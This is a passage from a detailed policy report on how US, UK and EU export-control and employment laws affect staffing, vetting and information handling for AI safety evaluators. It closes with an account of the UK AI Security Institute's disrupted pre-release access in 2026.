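- An American university can share unclassified data with its own full-time regular employees who live permanently in the United States, unless they are nationals of an embargoed country. A nonprofit evaluator can't use this.
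- The responsible agency can approve data for public release. The exemption applies even before anyone publishes the data, and it is the only one of these that extends to embargoed countries such as China.

A newer exemption covers Australia and the United Kingdom, but it doesn't help with the most sensitive tests. It applies only to "Authorized Users" within those two countries and the United States, according to a State Department notice in the Federal Register. It also excludes the technology listed in *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, which CustomsMobile reproduces. The list includes the munitions list entries for chemical agents, biological agents and nuclear weapons, and the related technical data. Canada has its own exemption, but Bloomfield and colleagues say it also leaves out biological agents.

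A British biologist therefore needs DDTC's approval to see ITAR data on biological weapons, just as an Indian one does. An evaluator that can't wait for approval has to limit the data to US persons, which may exclude the person who understands the subject best.

### Intrusion software and cyber tests

Cyber tests involve different entries on the control list. The EAR defines *intrusion software* as software designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protections, and then extract or change data or make a program follow outside instructions. The entries cover systems and software specially designed to generate, deliver or control intrusion software (ECCNs 4A005 and 4D004) and technology for developing it (in ECCN 4E001), but not intrusion software itself.

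An exploit that a model writes during a test is therefore not necessarily a listed item, but a detailed explanation of how to develop an exploit might be. The evaluator's own software could also be listed if it is specially designed to produce and launch exploits.

These controls began with the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls on military and dual-use items. Security researchers feared that the first version, from 2013, would require them to get licenses to report bugs. The member countries added exclusions in 2017, and the revised US controls took effect in March 2022.

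The technology controls now exclude *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or analyzing it with them. They also exclude *cyber incident response*, which means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. If a model finds a flaw in a program, the evaluator can send the details to the program's maintainers in Germany without a license under these entries. Sending the details to a colleague in London who only grades the model's answers is harder to call disclosure, because the colleague isn't helping to fix the flaw.

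License Exception ACE (Authorized Cybersecurity Exports), in section 740.22 of the EAR, covers many of the remaining cases. The listed items otherwise need a license for every country except Canada. ACE removes this requirement for most recipients, including the colleague in London, but it has four main limits:

- It does not cover countries under broad embargoes, such as Iran, or their nationals.
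- It mostly excludes government users from countries of concern, including China and Russia.
- It mostly excludes private recipients located in China, Russia and some other countries, although it does cover deemed exports to private individuals from those countries.
- Nobody may use it if they know, or have reason to know, that the recipient will use the item against a computer system without its owner's permission.

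Evaluators normally attack only systems they own or have permission to attack, so the last condition should rarely cause trouble. A test with a live internet connection needs more care, because a model might attack a system whose owner hasn't given permission.

### A Canadian, an Indian and a Chinese tester

Three testers on temporary visas work in San Francisco for a private American evaluator. One is Canadian, one Indian and one Chinese, and none has ever held another nationality or permanent residency elsewhere. The evaluator wants them to read the transcripts from three unpublished tests. The first test concerns production of a listed pathogen (not one of the two toxins that always need a license), the second modification of an agent for use as a weapon, and the third development of intrusion software.

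| Tester | Listed pathogen (EAR) | Agent modified as a weapon (ITAR) | Intrusion software (EAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | No license | DDTC approval | No license |
| Indian | No license | DDTC approval | License Exception ACE |
| Chinese | BIS license | DDTC approval, with a policy of denial | License Exception ACE, if not acting for a government |

India joined the Australia Group in 2018, so the Indian tester is in the same position as the Canadian for the pathogen. Both testers need approval for the ITAR test.

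The Chinese tester can read the intrusion software transcripts in San Francisco but not the pathogen transcripts, because BIS wrote an exception for cybersecurity work (ACE) and has written no equivalent for biology. ACE would generally stop covering the tester on a trip to Shanghai, since the tester would then be receiving the transcripts in China.

Even with a BIS license, it wouldn't be safe for the Chinese tester to run the pathogen test live. Just Security points out that a company can't always know in advance whether an answer will be EAR technology or ITAR technical data. It expects that developers may have to bar Chinese nationals from work designed to produce weapons-related answers, but not from models in general. By the same reasoning, US persons should probably run the live sessions and share transcripts only after review.

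### Could an American break the law by running a test?

An all-American team avoids the problem of foreign recipients, but section 744.6 of the EAR, the rule on US persons' services to weapons programs, still applies. For biological weapons, it covers any service that a US person knows "may assist or benefit" their design, development or production. The rule defines US persons to include anyone in the United States, so it also applies to the three foreign testers in San Francisco.

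This rule doesn't depend on the control list. The same is true of the "catch-all" controls on exports for weapons programs, which CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, traces to the early 1990s.

Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an American safety researcher who gets a model to describe steps toward modifying a pathogen for use as a weapon. They argue that the researcher hasn't broken the rule, because testing a model is fundamentally different from developing a weapon, and good-faith work to prevent misuse shouldn't count as assistance. But they want BIS to confirm this, since researchers may avoid useful work if they think it could send them to prison.

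The argument is good. A competent test is not part of a weapons program, and the evaluator has every reason to believe that only people working on safety will receive the answers. But "may assist or benefit" is loose wording, and the rule has no explicit exception for good intentions, so much depends on how the evaluator handles the answers. It has a strong defense if it keeps them on a restricted system and records why it asked for them, and a weaker one if it leaves answers containing detailed instructions on a shared drive that outsiders can reach.

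### General authorizations and a safe harbor

In September 2025 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked companies and the public which federal regulations hinder AI innovation or adoption (Federal Register, 2025). In OpenAI's reply of October 27, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), asked that BIS and DDTC either issue general authorizations for exports and deemed exports in safety work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive" risks, or confirm that companies don't need these authorizations. Companies could then test with "vetted personnel" without what Lehane called a lengthy license approval process. The letter gives no example of a test that licensing delayed or prevented, so it is better evidence of what OpenAI wants than of how serious the problem is.

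Bloomfield and colleagues propose something similar with more conditions. They would start with guidance from both agencies on how to choose and use the right license, expedited reviews with guaranteed response times, and confirmation that good-faith biosecurity testing needs no license under the rules on US persons. They would then add a safe harbor, consisting of a new EAR license exception and a parallel ITAR exemption, that would let approved organizations work with foreign specialists without applying case by case. In return, these organizations might have to screen staff, follow biosecurity protocols, keep records for the government and undergo audits. The proposal would also cover chemical, radiological and nuclear tests, because companies usually run them at the same time.

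One suggested condition is that the foreign specialists come from low-risk countries. An EAR safe harbor with that condition would add fairly little for biology, because most transfers to Australia Group members already need no license. The ITAR exemption would matter much more, since even Canadian specialists currently need approval.

DDTC could reasonably object that licensing lets officials vet people before they see information about weapons. A safe harbor would leave this check to organizations that are often in a hurry. Audits would help, but they can't undo a disclosure. BIS denied none of about 1,000 applications, which suggests that reviewing allied recipients individually achieves little, although those applications weren't for answers that testers had deliberately elicited from an AI model. License Exception ACE is a better precedent because it shows that BIS can permit defensive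 work while still excluding the recipients and uses that concern it.

Strict rules may also encourage testing. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that a developer may be responsible for an export if its public model gives a foreign user controlled biological information. A developer that takes this seriously has a reason to test the model carefully before release. This is a good argument for strict rules on public release, but it doesn't justify making the tests hard to run.

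A developer might also avoid testing for controlled information, because knowing that a model can produce it would make a later release harder to defend. This would be a poor defense against civil liability, which is strict according to Just Security, meaning that a company can be liable without intending or knowing about the violation. Not knowing could help the developer avoid criminal penalties, however, since these generally require willfulness.

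As of early December 2026, neither BIS nor DDTC appears to have granted OpenAI's request or adopted the safe harbor. The closest step came in June, when National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with AI companies. Just Security reports that the memorandum lists help with personnel vetting as a possible form of assistance. Vetting might strengthen a license application, but it doesn't replace the license.

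## Which of an evaluator's staff may take part in a test?

Most tests release no controlled information, and an evaluator's staff of any nationality may take part in them unless the government has restricted the model itself. Before a weapons-related test, an American evaluator has to decide which staff may see which of the model's answers, and usually records this in a technology control plan.

The law doesn't require every employer of foreign staff to have such a plan, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for one with every application for a deemed export license. An effective compliance program can also reduce the penalty for a violation, according to BIS's *Export Compliance Toolkit*.

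### The six parts of a technology control plan

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Export FAQs* list what BIS looks for in a technology control plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. Aerospace and chip companies have used such plans for decades, mostly to protect drawings, files and machines that already exist, whereas a model can produce controlled information in an office that previously had none.

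Management commitment usually means a signed statement from the organization's head. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Compliance Guidelines* put it under the heading "Export compliance flows from the top down". An evaluator's statement should name someone who can stop a test while it is running, preferably someone other than the person leading it. MIT's *Export Compliance Management Plan* (2025) separates these roles. The researcher explains why they need controlled material and proposes procedures, the export control team reviews them, the vice president for research approves them, and a compliance officer signs. A small nonprofit can't copy all of this, but it can require two people to agree.

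The main physical security risk in a model test is that a colleague could read the screen from the next desk or others could overhear a call. The simplest precaution is to run weapons-related sessions in a separate room.

Information security changes the most. In other industries, a log of who opened which file shows who reached controlled information, but a model may produce that information only when someone asks the right question. Khawam and Schnabel, writing in Just Security in July 2026, therefore recommend logging prompts and answers. Logs deter misuse, help detect violations and provide the records for a voluntary disclosure, in which an organization reports its own violation to the government. Merely potential access isn't a release under the EAR, so if the log also records who opened each transcript, it would help show that a foreign engineer who never opened a transcript didn't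 receive the information in it.

The test log may become the evaluator's largest collection of controlled information, so access to it needs to be as limited as access to the test. The log should include the model's chain of thought, because a model can work out a dangerous procedure there and then refuse to give it in the answer. The regulations require organizations to keep export records for five years, but a developer may want the evaluator to delete transcripts much sooner, so the developer and evaluator should agree before the test on who keeps what.

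Some evaluators already limit which staff can see confidential information, for reasons other than export control. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that only researchers evaluating a model can generate or see its answers. Staff label documents and chat channels with one of six confidentiality levels, and technical controls prevent accidental sharing. An export control plan would also divide people working on the same evaluation by nationality.

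METR also gives new staff one-to-one confidentiality training, including mock questioning. Testers could practice in the same way for what to do when a model's answer goes further than expected. They should stop, leave the transcript where it is and call the person in charge of the plan. The natural reaction would be to paste the answer into a group chat and ask whether it looks serious, but that could violate export controls.

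An evaluator has to review its own export control compliance more often than organizations in other industries do, because a question that one model answers vaguely may draw export-controlled information from its successor. For comparison, MIT's Audit Division most recently audited export control at the university in 2023. An evaluator should sort its questions again for every new model and check a sample of the logs after each sensitive test.

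### How much vetting each person needs

The evaluator first determines whether each staff member is a US person and, if not, which countries count for that person under each export control regime. It also checks names against the Consolidated Screening List, which combines government lists of restricted people and organizations.

A person's other employer can also affect whether a license is needed. In its FAQs, BIS considers an Indian citizen who used to work for an Indian organization on the Entity List. An American company may hire this person and needs a license only for technology that would require one for export to India. But if the person is on sabbatical from the listed organization, a release to them counts as a release to the organization, and even uncontrolled technology that is subject to the EAR needs a license. An evaluator that borrows specialists from universities should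 therefore ask which organizations still employ them.

Khawam and Schnabel propose scaling further vetting to the harm a person's access could cause:

- Most employees need only the status and list checks.
- People who query unreleased models, or run biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber tests, need a review of their foreign contacts.
- The few who could move raw weights or disable safeguards need more rigorous vetting, which for the most sensitive roles could follow the government's guidelines for security clearances. These consider foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability. A detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting would support the decision.

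This works well for a developer, where most employees would be in the lightest group. It is more burdensome for an evaluator, whose staff spend most of their time querying unreleased models. A small evaluator could reasonably reserve the full contacts review for the dangerous tests, since someone who checks an unreleased model for flattery is unlikely to learn much that a foreign government wants.

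The contacts review comes from the ITAR. eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* sets out a test of "substantive contacts" with restricted countries, including China. These include regular travel there, continuing contact with the country's nationals, business relationships, a residence or a salary. An employee who has substantive contacts with people from certain countries is presumed to be a diversion risk unless DDTC decides otherwise, but nationality alone doesn't bar anyone.

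The test is stricter than it sounds, because someone who left China 15 years ago and calls their parents every week has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. An evaluator that applied the test mechanically would flag almost every immigrant from a restricted country, so a person has to judge what the contacts mean.

An American evaluator also can't use this exemption in place of a license, because it covers foreign organizations that are already authorized to receive the data and want to share it with employees of other nationalities. A US employer can use the exemption's test only as a model for its own vetting, and passing it doesn't entitle an Indian employee in San Francisco to see ITAR technical data.

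### What a deemed export license application requires

BIS returns any application that lists more than one foreign person. The applicant submits a letter of explanation, a resume, the technology control plan, and copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization.

The resume has to give the person's place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency, education, jobs, publications and military service, and explain any gaps. BIS's policy is to approve the application if the risk of diversion is acceptable and the applicant agrees to the license conditions.

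The letter must give the exact address where the release will happen, so an evaluator working in a developer's offices should list those offices as well as its own. The letter must also identify the technology by ECCN and define its limits. BIS says "for research purposes" is not a sufficient description of the use.

Those limits are hard to define for a model test because nobody knows in advance what the model will answer. An application to question an unreleased model about biology can't be precise, and BIS might reasonably wonder what it was approving. Evaluators will probably do better if they apply to read reviewed transcripts, because that application can be precise, for example by covering only one pathogen.

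After approval, the employee certifies in writing that they understand the conditions, and the employer reports once a year on the employee's immigration and employment status. BIS says employers often report "no change" when a visa or work permit has expired. The license is valid only while those documents are valid, so this mistake could leave an employee working without authorization. The yearly report may not be required for a visit shorter than a year, such as when a specialist joins for one test.

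### Why Chinese nationals face the hardest cases

Outside cybersecurity work, Chinese nationals usually need an individual license for controlled technology under the EAR. Under the ITAR, the State Department's policy is to deny them licenses, so even a clean record and a careful plan are unlikely to help.

Many of the people an evaluator might want to hire come from China. Khawam and Schnabel cite a finding that 38% of the researchers who published at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had their undergraduate education there. That figure measures education, not citizenship, and some of these researchers are now US citizens or permanent residents, to whom none of these restrictions apply. Even so, a ban on Chinese nationals would probably deprive the field of a lot of expertise.

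The officials' concern has some basis, since a person with relatives in China may come under pressure that a Canadian wouldn't. But the legal problem arises only with controlled information. For everything else, Khawam and Schnabel would judge a person by their contacts and conduct. Some officials wanted much broader limits. The Information reported that they had suggested barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models altogether, before industry objections kept the idea out of the June executive order.

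### What employment law forbids

An evaluator that hires only Americans to be safe on export controls could violate the Immigration and Nationality Act, which generally forbids employers to hire, fire or recruit on the basis of citizenship, immigration status or national origin. The U.S. Department of Justice's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) tells employers not to use the ITAR or EAR as a reason to limit jobs in this way. Both sets of rules control what an employer may share with someone after hiring them, and neither contains hiring requirements.

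The Act's citizenship rules apply to any employer with at least four employees, including small evaluators. Its national-origin rules apply to employers with four to 14 employees, and a different federal statute covers national origin at larger ones.

The Act's ban on citizenship discrimination protects US citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents, but not workers on temporary visas. Those workers still have protection against discrimination based on national origin. Refusing to hire a Chinese applicant because a license is unavailable is therefore legally different from refusing because the applicant is Chinese, but an employer could struggle to prove which reason it had.

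A developer might ask an evaluator to send only US citizens. The Justice Department recognizes limits on citizenship or immigration status that come from a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. A private developer's preference is none of these, so the evaluator shouldn't base its hiring on it. The Immigration and Nationality Act deals with hiring and firing, so assigning existing staff to tests by citizenship is easier to defend under it, though state law may also cover assignments.

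The way an employer checks status can be discriminatory too. Under a settlement that the National Law Review describes, General Motors had to stop requiring permanent residents to present foreign passports as a condition of employment. The requirement was also useless for export control, because a permanent resident isn't a foreign person. An evaluator should first ask only whether someone is a US person, and ask about foreign citizenships only if the answer is no.

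The Justice Department advises employers to make these checks only for positions that involve controlled items, and to keep them separate from Form I-9, which employers use to verify permission to work. Covington's *Achieving Compliance in Hiring Under U.S. Export Control and Anti-Discrimination Laws* (2024) notes that the department has continued to investigate companies that misread the export rules.

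In California, an employer that uses an outside firm's "investigative consumer report" for a background investigation must also disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written authorization and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons, who works on countering economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent checks for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to the candidate.

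Lyons has a point about sources and methods, but secrecy also makes mistakes hard to correct. If an investigator confuses a researcher with someone of the same name, the researcher can't correct the error without knowing about it. Khawam and Schnabel suggest that the federal government could do the sensitive checks and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state procedures for a few defined roles. Either change would make vetting easier, but a rejected employee might never learn the reason.

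### A 12-person evaluator

Suppose a private nonprofit in San Francisco has 12 employees. Five are US citizens, one of whom was born in China. A Brazilian has a green card and an Iranian has asylum. The other five are on temporary visas: a Canadian, an Indian, a Briton who used to be an Indian citizen, and two Chinese citizens, one of whom is an engineer and the other the team's best virologist.

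A developer hires the nonprofit to test an unreleased model for deception, hacking ability and knowledge of a listed pathogen. No government letter covers the model, and the developer's briefing contains no controlled information. The test does not include the two toxins that always need a license.

| Staff | Deception test | Hacking test | Live pathogen test | Pathogen transcripts, after a reviewer removes any ITAR data |
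|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven US persons, including the Brazilian and the Iranian | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian | Yes | Yes | Not without DDTC approval | Yes |
| Indian and Briton | Yes | Yes, under License Exception ACE | Not without DDTC approval | Yes |
| Two Chinese citizens | Yes | Yes, under License Exception ACE, if not acting for a government | No | Only with a BIS license |

Passports alone don't determine who may take part. The Iranian may run the live pathogen test, but the Briton may not. The American born in China has the same access as the other citizens, and extra vetting based on birthplace would invite a discrimination claim. If the nonprofit reviews foreign contacts for the pathogen test, it should do so for everyone who takes part.

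The Chinese engineer maintains the software that runs all three tests. The nonprofit can keep the engineer on the project, but it should put the pathogen transcripts on a separate system that someone else administers.

The virologist is the harder case. They can write questions and an answer key, because a person doesn't receive information they already know. American colleagues can run the sessions and tell the virologist that the model got seven out of ten questions right, since a score reveals no technology. But the virologist can't read the model's answers without a license, so they can't identify answers that sound plausible but would fail in a laboratory. Identifying those answers may be the most valuable thing a specialist does in such a test.

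### Excluding foreign staff, dividing the work or seeking licenses

| | Cost | Delay | Lost expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude foreign staff from every test | Little paperwork, but a risk of discrimination claims | None | Five of 12 people, even where the law lets them work |
| Divide the work | A written plan, separate systems and expert review of transcripts | Probably days, for the review | Mostly in the pathogen test |
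| Seek licenses | Staff time and legal fees, plus registration with DDTC for ITAR data | A month or more for a first BIS license | Little if the government approves, but the ITAR route is effectively closed to Chinese nationals |

Excluding everyone makes sense only for a short test in which nearly every answer could be controlled. Dividing the work is the best default because it keeps all 12 people on the deception and hacking tests and loses expertise only where the law is strict. Expert review is the main cost, so the nonprofit would share only a sample of the pathogen transcripts.

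Writing the plan need not take long. The State Department estimates an average of 10 hours per respondent for the plans and screening records under the ITAR exemption for foreign organizations, according to PolicyRisk's *State Dept's Endless Quest for Security Paperwork Feedback*. An evaluator starting from nothing would probably need longer, but even several times as much work would be a smaller loss than losing a virologist. For early discussions with a research sponsor, MIT also lets the few people who will receive restricted information simply record by email how they will protect and dispose of it. This would suit an evaluator's first briefing from a developer.

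Licenses are worth seeking for permanent staff whose expertise the evaluator needs repeatedly. This nonprofit should apply to BIS for a license for the virologist now, before its next pathogen test, and divide the work in the meantime. It has little reason to apply for the engineer, who can do the job without reading the transcripts.

### Who runs the plan inside a developer's offices

An embedded evaluator can't carry out most of a plan by itself, because the developer controls the rooms, accounts and logs. Transluce, for example, will use OpenAI's devices and workspace, as METR's team uses Anthropic's. The developer also releases its technology to the evaluator's staff, so it would normally be responsible for any license. The evaluator knows its employees' histories and has to make sure that they don't take controlled information back to colleagues who lack authorization. The contract should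 specify each side's duties, including who decides that a foreign tester must leave a session.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published a nationality condition for embedded evaluators. Anthropic said in September that many details were still being worked out. Its published criteria include expertise and independence, and independence means, among other things, that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. OpenAI's right to screen Transluce's staff comes closest to a nationality condition.

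OpenAI's general contract terms suggest what such screening could involve. The *Supplier Security Measures* let OpenAI run its own security checks on suppliers' staff and set limits based on location rather than citizenship, covering sanctioned places, war zones and countries under a US "do not travel" warning. The *Professional Services Security Measures* require subcontractors to verify identity to a strict federal standard and to screen staff's backgrounds as far as the law permits. Whether either document binds an evaluator depends on the evaluator's contract.

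A developer's control over staffing and logs also threatens an evaluator's independence. The developer could cite "security" to keep out a tester whose last report was embarrassing, and it could read the evaluator's prompts to see what the team suspects. An evaluator can ask the developer to explain each rejection and to let only security staff read the logs. Transluce can take disputes about access "or other conditions" to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce has also promised to report which access requests OpenAI declined, though its terms include no such promise about rejected staff. OpenAI has agreed that Apollo Research can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, so Apollo should be able to tell readers if a nationality rule kept a specialist off its team.

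## Which rules bind evaluators outside the United States?

An evaluator outside the United States must follow US rules for any item it holds that is subject to them, and its own country's export law for anything it sends abroad. British and EU export laws do not restrict most model testing. Neither listed model weights at the end of 2025, and neither has a general deemed export rule. The UK and EU amend their control lists often, so an evaluator should check the current text before a transfer. The UK AI Security Institute's biggest obstacle in September 2026 was an informal request from the White House, which no export law required.

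### How US rules follow an item abroad

If a London nonprofit receives a controlled document from a developer in San Francisco and forwards it to a colleague in Singapore, that is a reexport. It needs a license if sending the document directly from San Francisco to Singapore would need one. Only someone in the United States can apply to BIS for an export license, but the nonprofit can apply for a reexport license itself. If the document came to London under a license, the conditions of that license apply too.

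A report that British staff write in London can become subject to the EAR if it draws on controlled US technology, but not merely because it is about an American model. The US content does not make the report subject to the EAR if it makes up no more than 25% of the value of the foreign technology, or 10% for destinations such as Iran. Leaving the US material out is much easier than relying on this rule, which for technology requires the nonprofit to send BIS a one-time report first. It is also hard to say what share of a safety report's value comes from one paragraph.

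BIS has little direct power over a charity in London, but it can stop American companies from supplying the charity, which would end its work on American models.

### Releases to a foreign evaluator's own staff

If the London nonprofit shows the document to an Indian employee in the same office, it may make a deemed reexport to India. Section 734.20 of the EAR lists releases that do not count as deemed reexports. The nonprofit must itself be authorized to receive the technology, either because no license is necessary or because a license or exception covers it. It can then release the technology to an employee in any of these situations:

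- The nonprofit is certain of the employee's most recent citizenship or permanent residency, and the technology could go to that country without a license or under a license exception.
- The person is a permanent and regular employee and a national only of countries in "Country Group A:5", about three dozen close partners of the United States that include India and Japan. The release has to take place in one of those countries or in the United States.
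- The person is a permanent and regular employee from anywhere else, the release takes place in a country where the nonprofit operates (or in the United States), and the nonprofit has effective procedures against diversion. The employee must also have a security clearance from the host government, or the nonprofit must screen them for substantive contacts with arms-embargoed countries, have them sign a nondisclosure agreement and keep a technology security plan.

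In the last situation, organizations in Britain and a few other countries can instead rely on their governments' arrangements for ITAR data.

A permanent and regular employee is someone the nonprofit employs for at least a year, or a long-term contractor who works full time and only for the nonprofit. A virologist on a two-week contract doesn't qualify.

Under these rules, whether an evaluator needs a license can depend on which office they work in. A Chinese virologist on a work visa in San Francisco needs a BIS license to read transcripts about producing a listed pathogen. The same virologist, permanently employed in London, might be able to read them without one if the screening finds no worrying contacts. If the virologist obtained indefinite leave to remain (British permanent residency) after their Chinese citizenship, BIS treats them as British, and showing them the transcripts in London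 isn't a deemed reexport.

BIS modeled this approach on an ITAR exemption that the State Department created in response to complaints from foreign employers that US nationality rules forced them to break their own discrimination laws. The British Equality Act treats nationality as part of race, so a London evaluator that kept Chinese staff away from every American document could face a discrimination claim.

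The ITAR are still stricter, because the evaluator first needs DDTC's approval to receive the technical data. It can then usually share unclassified data with regular employees who are nationals only of countries in NATO or the EU, or of Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. An Indian employee would need a security clearance or the contacts screening.

### What British law controls

The main British instrument is the Export Control Order 2008. One of its schedules lists military items and another lists dual-use items that only the UK controls. Most dual-use entries are in the annex to a 2009 EU regulation that Britain kept after leaving the EU. The government publishes all of these together as the UK Strategic Export Control Lists.

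Many entries on the UK's control list have the same numbers and nearly the same wording as the American ones, because they come from the same international arrangements. The UK therefore controls technology for producing listed pathogens and for developing intrusion software. In 2024 it also added quantum computers and some semiconductor technology on its own initiative, which shows that it could list model weights without waiting for other countries.

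The Order requires a license to send listed software or technology abroad by email or other electronic media, just as it does to ship a disk. It covers a telephone call only if someone reads out the relevant part of a document or describes it so closely that the listener learns substantially what they would from reading it. A British evaluator can therefore discuss its general findings by phone with a developer abroad without a license, but needs one to dictate a controlled protocol.

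British export controls usually depend on where the recipient is, not their nationality. An evaluator in London can show a listed document to an Indian or Chinese colleague in the office without an export license. The main exception is for weapons of mass destruction. If someone knows that technology may be intended for such weapons abroad, or the government has told them so, they may need a license even to transfer it within the UK. Similar rules cover *technical assistance* for these weapons, such as training or advice. Helping an American developer repair its safeguards doesn't count as such assistance.

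British law also has something like the is-informed letter. The government can tell an exporter that an unlisted item needs a license because it may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in an embargoed country. It could use this power for a particular transfer of model weights.

Returning material to an American developer is also an export, which an evaluator could easily overlook. If a London biologist writes an answer key with unpublished details about producing a listed pathogen, uploading it to the developer's server in California exports listed technology from Britain to the United States. General licenses cover many transfers to close allies, so the evaluator may only have to register and keep records, but it has to check that the license covers the relevant control list entry. US License Exception ACE doesn't authorize this transfer under British law because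 it applies only to US export controls.

The British exclusions for public information and research also differ from the American ones. Information is in the public domain if it is available with no restrictions on sharing it except copyright. The research exclusion covers only *basic scientific research*, which aims mainly at new knowledge of fundamental principles rather than a practical goal. Testing whether a company's product is safe to release has a practical goal, so it probably doesn't qualify, even if the evaluator publishes the results.

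### What EU law controls

EU Regulation 2021/821 applies in all member states and still applies in Northern Ireland. National authorities issue the licenses, so an evaluator in Paris applies to the French authority and one in Berlin to the German authority. The EU updated its control list in November 2025, adding quantum computers and more semiconductor items but not model weights.

The Regulation defines an export to include sending software or technology electronically to a destination outside the EU, or making it available in electronic form to people outside the EU. A download link for a colleague in Singapore clearly fits this definition. The wording is less clear for a hosted model, which the colleague can use but never obtains. Lawyers have struggled with the same question under the EAR, where BIS has at least answered it in three letters.

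For technical assistance, the Regulation goes slightly further than the Order. It covers help given from the EU to people elsewhere and help given to a resident of a non-EU country who is temporarily in the EU. The second part is the closest thing in EU law to a deemed export rule, but it depends on residence. The provider needs a license only if the help relates to listed items and the authorities have said those items may be intended for weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider that knows of such a use must notify the authorities, who then decide whether the help needs a license. Residents of several partner countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, are exempt.

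A Chinese engineer who lives in Paris and works for an evaluator there is not a temporary visitor, so EU law puts no general restriction on what the engineer can read.

Listed technology can also move between EU countries without a license, except for a short list of especially sensitive items. But if the technology came from the United States, moving it from Paris to Berlin is still a reexport under the EAR.

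### One transcript and five recipients

Suppose the London nonprofit has used a model on a server in California and received a transcript with unpublished, EAR-controlled instructions for producing a listed pathogen. The pathogen isn't one of the two toxins with special rules, and nobody involved intends to make a weapon. The table shows what each country's law requires before the nonprofit shares the transcript.

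| Recipient | US rules | British law |
|---|---|---|
| British colleague in London | No further license | No license |
| Indian colleague in London on a work visa | No license, because India is in the Australia Group | No license |
| Chinese colleague in London on a work visa | No license if the colleague is a permanent and regular employee and meets the screening conditions | No license |
| The developer's team in San Francisco | Not a reexport, but the developer must consider its own foreign staff | An export, which a general license may cover |
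| Colleague in Singapore | BIS license | Export license |

A Singaporean government body might avoid the BIS license under License Exception GOV. The nonprofit would still need the British one.

### How the UK institute lost and regained early access

The UK AI Security Institute has had much deeper access to American models than most private evaluators. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) describes the access it gave the institute under a voluntary agreement when the institute began testing safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The institute received unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and versions of the models with some protections removed. It could also read the reasoning of the AI monitors that look for dangerous use, and OpenAI switched off its system for banning suspicious accounts. The two teams met about once a week,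 and the institute's work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

The arrangement depended on OpenAI's willingness to continue it. The institute has no legal power to make companies share models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

After the June license requirement for two Anthropic models ended, Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 for approved partners on September 1 but did not give it to the institute for testing. According to ITPro, this was the first time the institute had been excluded from testing an Anthropic model before release. The Financial Times reported that similar American organizations did get access. British officials feared a wider "protectionist shift" among US companies. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) describes a fear in Britain that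 only Washington would review frontier models.

Anthropic didn't tell the press why the UK AI Security Institute had no access to the model. Its launch announcement, quoted in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), said the model was available only to "a set of U.S. organizations". Anthropic added that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. So the government was involved in some way, but the announcement doesn't say whether the government had asked Anthropic to exclude the institute.

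On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. On September 22, Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI had launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*, understood the request to cover these models.

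A senior US official gave two reasons. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies. The official also said this had been US policy "with every new frontier model that comes out".

The security reason makes most sense for Mythos 5.1, which had relaxed safeguards and went only to selected organizations. If a model can find flaws in government software, it is reasonable to want time to fix them before another government, even a close ally, gets the model. The reason is weaker for models that companies are about to sell to the public, since anyone might use them to look for the same flaws a few days later. It still applies to some extent because the institute often tests versions with fewer safeguards than the public gets.

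It is also unclear how consistently the policy was applied. A Cabinet Office spokesperson told ITPro in early September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the previous week, before its public release. That fits the official's account only if US agencies had already finished with the model, or if the policy was less strict than the official suggested.

The spokesperson also said the British government wanted access because AI risks "do not stop at national borders". Britain has its own interest too, because people and companies there use American models and the government wants to know what those models can do before attackers find out.

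The Telegraph reported on October 11 that the Trump administration had reversed its request. American developers could again give the institute early access without getting into trouble with the administration, according to Reuters' account in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies had not commented. The reports give no reason for the change.

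Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that access returned after 17 days. That is the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the request was publicly known. The institute had gone without Mythos 5.1 since at least September 1, and the White House may have made its request before Politico heard about it.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2, 2026) reports on its pre-deployment testing, which included a pre-release version of Anthropic's next Mythos model, Mythos 5.2. This is better evidence that the cooperation had resumed, at least with Anthropic, than the October press reports were.

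### A company's choice, an official request or a legal prohibition

From the institute's point of view, these episodes looked similar, because each time it couldn't test a model. Their legal status was different.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Status |
|---|---|---|
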